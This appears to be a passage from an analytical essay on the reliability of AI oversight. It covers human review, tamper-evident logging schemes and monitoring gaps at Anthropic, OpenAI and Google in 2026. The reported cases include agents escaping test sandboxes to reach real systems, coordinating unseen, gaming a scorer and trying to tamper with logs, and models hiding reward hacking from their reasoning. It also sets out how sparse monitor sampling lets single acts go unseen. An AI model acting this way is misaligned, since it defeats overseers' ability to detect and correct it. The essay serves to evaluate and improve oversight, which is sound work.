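Experiments support some of these requirements more than others. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about automation bias, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Working separately should help, because neither person can leave the checking to the other, as Skitka's pairs could. But both people see the same suggested match, and Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions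 although they worked alone.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and no method for measuring it. A company can train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep a complete record of their approvals without learning whether they catch 70% of errors or 7%.

### Is the oversight fictional?

Critics argue that much human review is largely nominal. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", meaning that a person formally supervises the system but has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or the authority to say no. They add that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the reason may be "either strong model performance or ceremonial review". Their article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem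 is.

Defenders of review reply that these faults come from how organisations set it up, and that organisations can correct them. The experiments give them some support. Skitka's students caught 97% of the six critical events when they had no aid, so the task was well within their ability. The most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Kasneci and Kasneci largely agree that review can work, and recommend minimum review times, access to the original evidence, clear authority to override the system and regular measurement, including the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

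The two sides mainly disagree about how much time, information and authority achieve when nobody measures what reviewers catch. These conditions make good review possible, but Skitka's students had accurate gauges and explicit warnings about the aid, and they still missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. An organisation that provides the right conditions therefore still has to measure its reviewers' catch rate. Once it knows that rate, it can use the number of correct rejections to estimate how many errors got through, by the same arithmetic as for faults planted in a program. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, seven correct rejections in 1,000 cases mean that about three errors probably got through, provided that the errors planted to test reviewers were as hard to catch as real ones and the approval log is intact.

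As with other planted cases, the errors should be rare, and 200 of them give a much more precise estimate of the catch rate than 20. They should also arrive on ordinary working days, when the reviewers are as busy as usual.

A company can also hide the AI system's recommendation in a random sample of cases and have reviewers decide for themselves. Suppose they refuse 8% of loan applications when they can't see the recommendation, but only 2% of similar applications when they can see it and the system recommends approving nearly all of them. The recommendation is evidently changing their decisions, possibly for the better, so someone has to work out the right answer for the applications that reviewers would decide differently with and without it. If the system is wrong about many of those, the reviewers could have caught its errors but were deferring to it instead.

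## Can the log itself be trusted?

Estimates of how many errors a reviewer or detector missed start from counts in a log, which someone may have altered. Equifax could work out what had been taken because the attackers did not tamper with the logs. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, note that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first.

Cryptographers address this question with tamper-evident logs, which are built so that people can detect later changes or deletions. Many organisations now use such logs to oversee AI systems. But Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that investigators can have a fully intact log and still be unable to answer their question from it. How much a better log helps depends on what went wrong. Someone may have changed an entry, deleted one or cut off the end of the log, or the event may never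 have reached the log.

### A log with five entries

Suppose a company logs the use of its customer database. The logging program also writes a "nothing to report" entry every 15 minutes.

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Nothing to report |
| 2 | 09:04 | New account "temp7" created |
| 3 | 09:11 | temp7 read 40,000 customer records |
| 4 | 09:15 | Nothing to report |
| 5 | 09:22 | temp7 changed the server's settings |

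At 09:23 the intruder behind temp7 takes full control of the machine, including the logging program. To hide the theft, the intruder could change 40,000 to 40 in entry 3, delete that entry, or cut off entries 3 to 5. The intruder had also used temp7 at 09:18 to send the records to an outside address, but the log has no entry for this because nobody had programmed the database to log exports.

The sequence numbers reveal a careless deletion, because entry 4 would follow entry 2. They don't reveal missing entries at the end of the log or a changed number of records, and an intruder who deletes entry 3 can hide the gap by renumbering the later entries.

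### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*F*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *F*₂), *F*₄ = *H*(entry 4, *F*₃), and so on.

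If the intruder changes entry 3, the entry no longer matches *F*₃. If the intruder also replaces *F*₃, then *F*₄ no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old *F*₃. Deleting entry 3 also causes a mismatch at *F*₄, because the program didn't compute *F*₄ directly from *F*₂.

However, anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who controls the machine can change entry 3 and recompute *F*₃, *F*₄ and *F*₅ in well under a second, leaving a consistent chain. Only someone who had copied the original *F*₅ elsewhere would notice. That one copy is enough to reveal a change to any of the five entries.

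### Keys that the machine erases

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a defence against such rewriting in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a similar one that uses a hash chain. It is called forward-secure logging. At the start, the logging machine and a trusted server elsewhere share a secret key. For every entry, the machine then does the following:

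1. It computes the entry's fingerprint.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the fingerprint. Nobody without that key can produce the right code.
3. It puts the key through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to get the next key.
4. It erases the old key.

At 09:23 the machine therefore holds only the sixth key. The intruder can calculate the seventh and eighth from it, but not the third, fourth or fifth. If the intruder changes entry 3, the fingerprints from that point on must change too, and the intruder can't produce the codes to go with them. The trusted server still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and find the false codes.

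Someone still has to check every code. Ma and Tsudik criticise a shortcut in which a reviewer checks the chain of fingerprints on the machine and sends only the last fingerprint and its code to the server. The intruder could change entry 3, recompute the chain, and add an entry 6 with a valid code from the sixth key. The reviewer's check would pass, although the codes on entries 3 to 5 would no longer match. The server would find the problem only when it received the whole log and checked each code.

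Forward-secure logging also protects only what the machine wrote before the break-in. The intruder can leave the first five entries alone and, from 09:23, write "nothing to report" every 15 minutes with a valid code each time. According to Ma and Tsudik, preventing this requires a trusted remote server or tamper-resistant hardware to help renew the keys. If the intruder had taken control before the machine logged anything suspicious, the log would contain no trace of the attack.

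### When the end is missing

Schneier and Kelsey wrote that an attacker could not destroy earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik object that this doesn't hold for the most recent entries while they are still on the machine. If the attacker removes entries 3 to 5 from a five-entry log, the remaining two still have correct numbers, fingerprints and codes. The server can't detect the deletion unless it has another way to determine how long the log should be.

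A closing entry helps once a log is finished, but a log that is still in use or that ended in a crash doesn't have one.

Regular "nothing to report" entries are better at revealing tampering when the machine also erases its keys. After the intruder cuts the log back to entry 2, anyone who looks at 09:30 will see that the 09:15 entry is missing. The intruder can't forge it, because the next entry must have number 3 and a code from the third key, which the machine has erased. Continuing with number 6 would leave a visible gap. The intruder's only other choice is to let the log go silent. A power failure would also silence it, so somebody has to investigate, as with a missed heartbeat.

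Whether writing log entries at a fixed rate is wasteful depends on the machine. Ma and Tsudik consider it wasteful, since most logs record events only when they happen. They put the minimum security data at 512 bits (64 bytes) per entry, so one extra entry a minute adds about 34 megabytes a year. That is negligible on a company server but could matter on an implanted medical device.

Their own solution is for the machine to merge each new authentication code into one running code for the whole log and then erase the separate code. A shortened log no longer matches the running code, and the intruder can't remove the contribution of entries 3 to 5 without the erased codes. An intruder with an old copy of the running code, perhaps from a backup made at 09:05, could still restore the log as it stood then, but the regular entries would expose that too.

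### Hash trees and outside witnesses

Forward-secure logging works only if the logging machine was trustworthy until someone broke into it. But a company may want to falsify its own logs, for instance after an accident. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever runs the log can't be trusted, and rely on outside auditors instead.

Crosby and Wallach estimate that auditors checking a hash chain of 80 million events could need 800 megabytes of data to confirm that it contains one randomly chosen event. Their own method needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a tree.

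In a log with eight entries, the program first computes a fingerprint for each entry. It then combines these in pairs to get four fingerprints, combines those to get two, and combines the last two to get one at the top. To check that entry 3 is in the log, an auditor who has the top fingerprint needs entry 3 and three other fingerprints:

- the fingerprint of entry 4, which gives the one for entries 3 and 4
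- the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, which gives the one for entries 1 to 4
- the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8, which gives the top one

If the result matches the top fingerprint the auditor already has, entry 3 is in the log unchanged. Doubling the length of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof needs about 20 fingerprints for a log of a million entries (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) and about 27 for 80 million.

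The company signs each new top fingerprint and gives it to outside witnesses. A second kind of proof shows that the log behind today's fingerprint begins with exactly the same entries as the log behind last week's. The company couldn't produce this proof if it had changed, deleted or cut off any of last week's entries.

A witness can only protect entries covered by a fingerprint it has already received. If a witness of the five-entry log last received a fingerprint after entry 2, the intruder could delete entries 3 to 5 without contradicting that fingerprint. A dishonest company could also show different histories to different witnesses, so the witnesses have to compare the fingerprints they received. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines.

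Certificate Transparency uses such trees on a large scale, as Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. The system keeps public logs of the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name.

This table compares the defences in the five-entry example.

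| Defence | Entry 3 changed | Entry 3 deleted | Entries 3–5 cut off | Export never logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | No | Only if the intruder doesn't renumber | No | No |
| Hash chain | Only if the intruder doesn't recompute it | Only if the intruder doesn't recompute it | No | No |
| Hash chain and erased keys | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with an entry due every 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
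| Witness with the top fingerprint from after entry 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Events that never reach the log

None of the defences reveals the missing export, because they protect an entry only after the logging program has written it. If Equifax had kept its inspection device's alerts in a tamper-evident log with a dozen witnesses, every check would have passed throughout the theft, because the device raised no alerts and the log would have accurately shown none.

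If the database numbers its messages before sending them to the logging program, a message lost on the way leaves a gap in the numbering. Numbering doesn't help with exports, because the database never created a message about them.

A designer can also require a log entry before an action can go ahead. Chrome and Safari reject a website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from the operators of public logs to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker. A database could likewise block exports of records until the log returned a receipt. The drawback, as with other controls that fail closed, is that a fault in the log would stop all exports. An intruder might also find a way to copy the data without going through this check.

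Otherwise, someone has to compare the log with a separate source. For exports, that source can be the company's network equipment, which measures the data leaving the building whether or not the database logs the export. Suppose staff take 200 exports from the network records and find 194 of them in the database log. They would estimate that the log is missing about 3% of exports, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

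A log, like a count of demands, has to come from a source independent of the safeguard. When one AI safeguard was switched off, its logging was switched off too, so the log didn't help anyone discover that the safeguard had stopped. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had switched off their own monitoring.

### A signal that faded without tampering

When developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, one thing they look for is remarks about reward hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing the task as intended. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which remarks about reward hacking became much rarer even though the model took no fewer shortcuts.

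Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. This happened in a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

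If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts in general, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but a developer who had tracked only the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Reasoning that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence that the solution contained none. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions at the start, and never mentioned one when it hadn't taken any. Among solutions with no mention of a shortcut, the share that contained one would have risen from 1.2% to 5%.

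In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model's remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A tamper-evident log would have recorded this reasoning in full and shown no problem, because nobody had altered the record. Google found the change by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning.

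### Intact records that don't answer the question

Even a log that contains every event may lack the details an investigator needs. Janssen gives the example of a company with two AI agents. Agent A can read confidential documents about a planned deal, and agent B can send messages to the company's traders. Both act within their permissions. The company breaks the rules only if information from A's documents reaches the traders through B.

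A basic log would show that A read a document and B later sent a message. The entries would be the same whether B's message contained the secret or an unrelated reminder, so nobody could tell from the log which one B sent.

Janssen argues that a record can be used to answer such a question only if it classifies events in legal terms and captures the relation on which the answer depends. In this case, it must mark the document as confidential and the recipient as barred from seeing it, and it must show whether the content of B's message came from A's document. Janssen applies the same test to whether a person could have intervened in an AI system's decision. A log of approvals isn't enough to establish this unless it also shows that the reviewer had the authority and enough time to stop the decision.

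The logical point seems right but is close to true by definition, and Janssen acknowledges that it would be trivial if companies' records already had both features. Janssen plans an experiment but has no results yet. Three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions, one using a plain log, one using a log that also shows where information came from, and one using records with both features.

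The test may also be stricter than many investigations require. If agent B had not written to the traders for a month and then messaged them one minute after A opened the document, a plain log would make a leak more probable without proving it. Civil courts often decide on the balance of probabilities, and a company can begin an investigation on weaker evidence.

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, ask when records justify relying on a control. In their invented example, AI agents run a delivery service, and a supervisor closes a region by withholding the routes into it. Over time, some agents store old routes and others learn to repair broken connections, so deliveries to the closed region continue. The supervisor can still withhold routes, and a log would correctly record this, but it no longer has any effect on deliveries.

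A better control is a gate that accepts a delivery only with current authorisation for its region. Suppose one agent gives another its authority to send out vehicles, and nobody logs the transfer. The gate may still stop every forbidden delivery, but the records also fit a history in which the second agent sends vehicles out without going through the gate. Han and Boyle call a control effective if it keeps the risk low enough, without stopping the rest of the service, in the history that actually occurred. They call it justified if it would do so in every history that fits the records. Because the records leave open that the second agent bypassed the gate, the gate is not justified, though it may be effective.

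Few controls could meet that standard in full, because almost any log is compatible with some undiscovered way around the control. Han and Boyle therefore let the supervisor add monitoring, make a narrower claim, or fall back on another restriction that the records do justify. They also suggest listing the assumptions behind each control and the events that should prompt a new check, such as any transfer of authority. Such a list for Equifax's inspection device would have included the certificate's expiry date.

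### Proof drills

An organisation can test whether its records are good enough by trying to use them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a regular exercise in which staff have a fixed time to reconstruct one recent decision that an AI system influenced, using records that an independent reviewer can check. The time limit depends on the risk, and Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

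In Bouzoukas's example, a company uses AI to sort customer complaints, and an investigator asks why a safety complaint received a low priority. The company can produce an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for what, but no record that connects the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final decision, so the investigator has to rely on what the staff say happened.

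To pass the drill, staff would need to produce:

- a timestamped record of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the version of the model in use, with its instructions, its main settings and the approvals for important changes
- the information that shaped the outcome, and its source
- the name of the person responsible, the checks made, monitoring results from the period, and the reasons for any later changes

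A failed drill shows a weakness in the company's records, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, as The Regulatory Review notes. The company should fix the weakness before repeating the drill. A successful drill is limited evidence too. Even if a company passes one a month for a year, the 95% upper bound on the share of cases it couldn't reconstruct is about 22%. That bound assumes the cases are chosen at random, so the staff who keep the records shouldn't pick them.

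The cases used in a drill should not all come from the log, because a decision that was never logged would then never come up. An examiner could take some cases from customers' letters or bank statements. If the company can find no trace of one of them, it has discovered an omission that no fingerprint or key would have revealed.

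## What independent checks found behind silent AI safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses programs called classifiers to read conversations with a model and block any that might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers kept no record for those eleven months, so in 2026 Anthropic had to reconstruct what had happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the case, drawing on the company's risk report of August 2026.

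The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which the platforms' traffic also carried. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Staff who reviewed flagged conversations therefore received none from the platforms, just as they would have if no contractor had asked about anything dangerous.

Counting flags separately for each source of traffic would probably have exposed the gap within days. Suppose a working classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 100,000. Over 133 million exchanges it would raise about 1,330 false alarms, or four a day. A week without one would then be less than a billionth as likely with a working classifier as with a failed one.

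### A "very low" rating while the gap was open

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included classifiers that outsiders had tried to defeat for rewards, and manual vetting of any user exempt from those classifiers. But about 50,000 people were exempt, and only outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic has since acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the least capable attackers it worries about.

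The reward scheme did test the classifiers, but only their sensitivity on traffic they examined. A bounty hunter can find a request that a classifier misses, but cannot find traffic that never reaches the classifier.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has revised its rating for that month to "low". The company also concluded that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right regardless of what the contractors asked, because the discovery showed that one of Anthropic's main safeguards could be off for most of a year without anyone noticing.

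### Rereading the raw transcripts

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could still look for misuse. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

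The 378 red-teaming transcripts show that the reviewing model could recognise at least some dangerous requests, but they don't give its miss rate, because that requires knowing how many similar transcripts it failed to flag. If Anthropic knows which contractors had biological red-teaming assignments, it could estimate the rate by counting how many of their transcripts the model flagged. It could also have had people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, although misuse may be so rare that a sample of any practical size would contain none.

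How much the clean result rules out depends heavily on that unknown rate. If the model flags a share *s* of harmful conversations, and *m* of them occurred outside the teams' own work and the red-teaming, the chance that it flagged none of those *m* is (1 − *s*)ᵐ. The table gives the largest *m* for which that chance is at least 5%, assuming staff would have recognised any harmful conversation they read.

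| Share of harmful conversations flagged | Largest number that could have gone unseen |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |

The calculation also assumes that the model misses each conversation independently. If one careful person wrote all of them in the same innocent-sounding way, the model might miss every one.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and building a weapon would probably take sustained help over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,660 each, so a contractor could have spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the argument is that the separate requests in a weapons project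 may each look harmless, and only their sequence reveals the project. A model that reads messages without connecting those from the same person would also have difficulty detecting such a project.

The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. Anthropic writes in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could ask for real help with a weapon and look like a conscientious tester. If the 30 transcripts that staff read were a random sample of the 378, as many as 34 of the 378 could be harmful and still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would take little work compared with having a model read 133 million exchanges. But even after reading them all, staff might not be able to tell a tester from an attacker who typed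 the same words.

The reread is decent evidence against widespread, open misuse, but much weaker evidence against misuse by a few patient people, whom this safeguard is mainly meant to stop.

### What the number 141,006 counts

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed another set of transcripts, from tests of its models' hacking skills. In these tests a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In some tests a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. Anthropic found three incidents, covering six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

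Staff began the review on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either, so a lack of complaints would not have been evidence that the tests were contained.

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, which it describes as runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi treats them all as runs in which the model had open access that nobody intended, which Anthropic has not said. The difference affects any rate calculated from the total. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but if only 1,000 of the runs really had open access, the rate among those would be about one in 170. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions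 about which period, models and types of test the number covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To get results quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The figure of 141,006 therefore counted only what the search had found, and nobody had compared it with the number it should have found.

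Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That gives only a little reassurance about its sensitivity, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like.

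### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Anthropic had started looking because of an incident at OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release.

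Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the technical report, describes several signs before the breach that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. Better detection would help with missed signs, but not with signs that somebody saw and nobody acted on. FirstEnergy failed to act on a warning in 2003, when its operator dismissed a neighbouring utility's telephone call about a failing line.

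OpenAI allowed three outsiders to spend a total of six days at its premises examining what its agents had done. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

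According to a summary in Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs. Activity on this scale must have left plenty of evidence, but getting it to someone who would understand it and stop the test was harder.

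The investigators were independent, but the scope of their investigation was less so. They examined June 26 to July 13, and OpenAI defined the incident itself as lasting from July 7 to 13. The investigators write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to their conclusions. This is a useful assurance about those weeks, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents had behaved in similar ways earlier in the year.

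### Would anyone have noticed?

Anthropic argues in its August report that a model is unlikely to be causing, or preparing to cause, a catastrophe without anyone knowing. In thezvi's summary of the argument, current models are bad at complicated reasoning unless they write it down, and bad at hiding what they do. A model that attempted something catastrophic would have to think about it many times, and monitors would probably catch it at least once. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" that month because of the cybersecurity incidents, but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

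"At least once" is a claim about probability that depends on how much the monitors read. ai.rud.is lists the coverage of Anthropic's internal traffic that the August report gives. The monitors are themselves Claude models and read transcripts after the event.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
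| Potentially harmful actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other programmed use with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If a monitor samples and recognises any one bad step with probability *q*, it catches at least one of *n* such steps with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 0.2% sampling and a monitor that recognises half of what it reads, *q* is 0.001. The monitor then has a 0.1% chance of catching a single bad step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 3,000. So Anthropic's argument is strong for long campaigns in monitored traffic but weak for a single decisive act. In unmonitored traffic, *q* is zero, so the monitor catches nothing however many steps there are.

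All of the cybersecurity incidents took place in traffic that was sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor could well have read parts of them. But if a monitor sees only one step of a hacking exercise, a model attacking a computer looks like it is doing its assigned work.

thezvi replies to the whole argument by pointing to the incidents and asking, "So, are you sure you would notice?" The record of how other gaps surfaced gives the question some force.

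| What had gone wrong | How people found out |
|---|---|
| Three intrusions during hacking tests | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| A fourth intrusion | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| Contractors obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use | An outsider tipped off Anthropic |
| Unmonitored agents ran on a cluster with very sensitive resources | One of them deleted a large number of jobs |
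| Filters on training data had been misconfigured for several model generations | Staff were investigating a recent model's behaviour |

The deleted jobs are perhaps the most awkward case. Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use when that employee gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to remove only its own, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. If the agent had done something less disruptive, the company might still not know about it.

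A list like this is biased against Anthropic, though, because nobody writes up a problem as a gap in monitoring when a monitor catches it within an hour. Each week, staff also read about 50 of the most concerning transcripts that the monitors pass to them, and the table doesn't include the problems caught this way. The cases show that there were gaps in coverage, but they provide little evidence of how well the monitors perform where they run.

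The July incidents also support part of Anthropic's case. The models wrote out their reasoning, and Anthropic found that they never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. Once staff looked, they found three of the four incidents within a day. Misbehaviour of this kind seems to leave readable traces, but nobody read the January transcript for about seven months. The critics' examples mostly concern whether anyone reads the traces, which the argument that models can't hide much doesn't address.

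The traces are also a concern. In a document quoted by thezvi, Anthropic estimates that its training process accidentally took account of the model's written reasoning in 5.1% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This kind of exposure seems to have made Google's model stop mentioning its shortcuts. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

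A model's written reasoning can mislead even when there is plenty of it. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the July transcripts, those that judged a model largely by its reasoning missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software on the public internet. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors accepted that claim. Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake in their first account of the incidents, and later wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its own statements.

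The two sides agree more on the conclusion than on the argument. thezvi would lean toward calling the risk "medium" but also thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely in the near term. The "low" rating may well be correct, but most of the support for it has to come from what the models can do. So much of these systems' traffic goes unread that a lack of alerts adds little evidence.

Outsiders have examined only parts of the reasoning. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February report adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of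 the August report but has not done so.

Anthropic asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal documents and messages. The review took 24 minutes and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

### What Anthropic has changed

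Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had mostly not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

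Testing partners must now confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Previously, everyone relied on it being configured correctly. Partners should also check that each exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another.

Anthropic tested its new controls on the July incidents, and its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, though the company had built them after studying those incidents. In some older cases, automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

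METR is now investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Those terms address the main limitation of the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

In updates published in October, Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development, which AI models would search for problems. The company has also automated its attacks on the biological classifiers. Across all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system matched or beat the best human attempt, and it took a day or two where the humans had taken weeks or months. This should give a much better measure of how often the classifiers fail on traffic they examine. A single test request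 through the contractors' platforms in May 2025 would have revealed the gap there. To catch another gap like it, someone would still have to send a test request through every route to the models and check that the classifiers block it.

By contrast, one of the October changes reduced checking. Anthropic stopped routinely checking a representative sample of its training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later rerun flagged nothing at all. If the check kept finding the same problems as the other reviews, it was at least working, and dropping a duplicate saves effort. But a duplicate is most useful when the original fails silently, as the training-data filters did for several generations of models. Anthropic could still save most of that effort by running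 the check a few times a year, with some planted violations in the sample.
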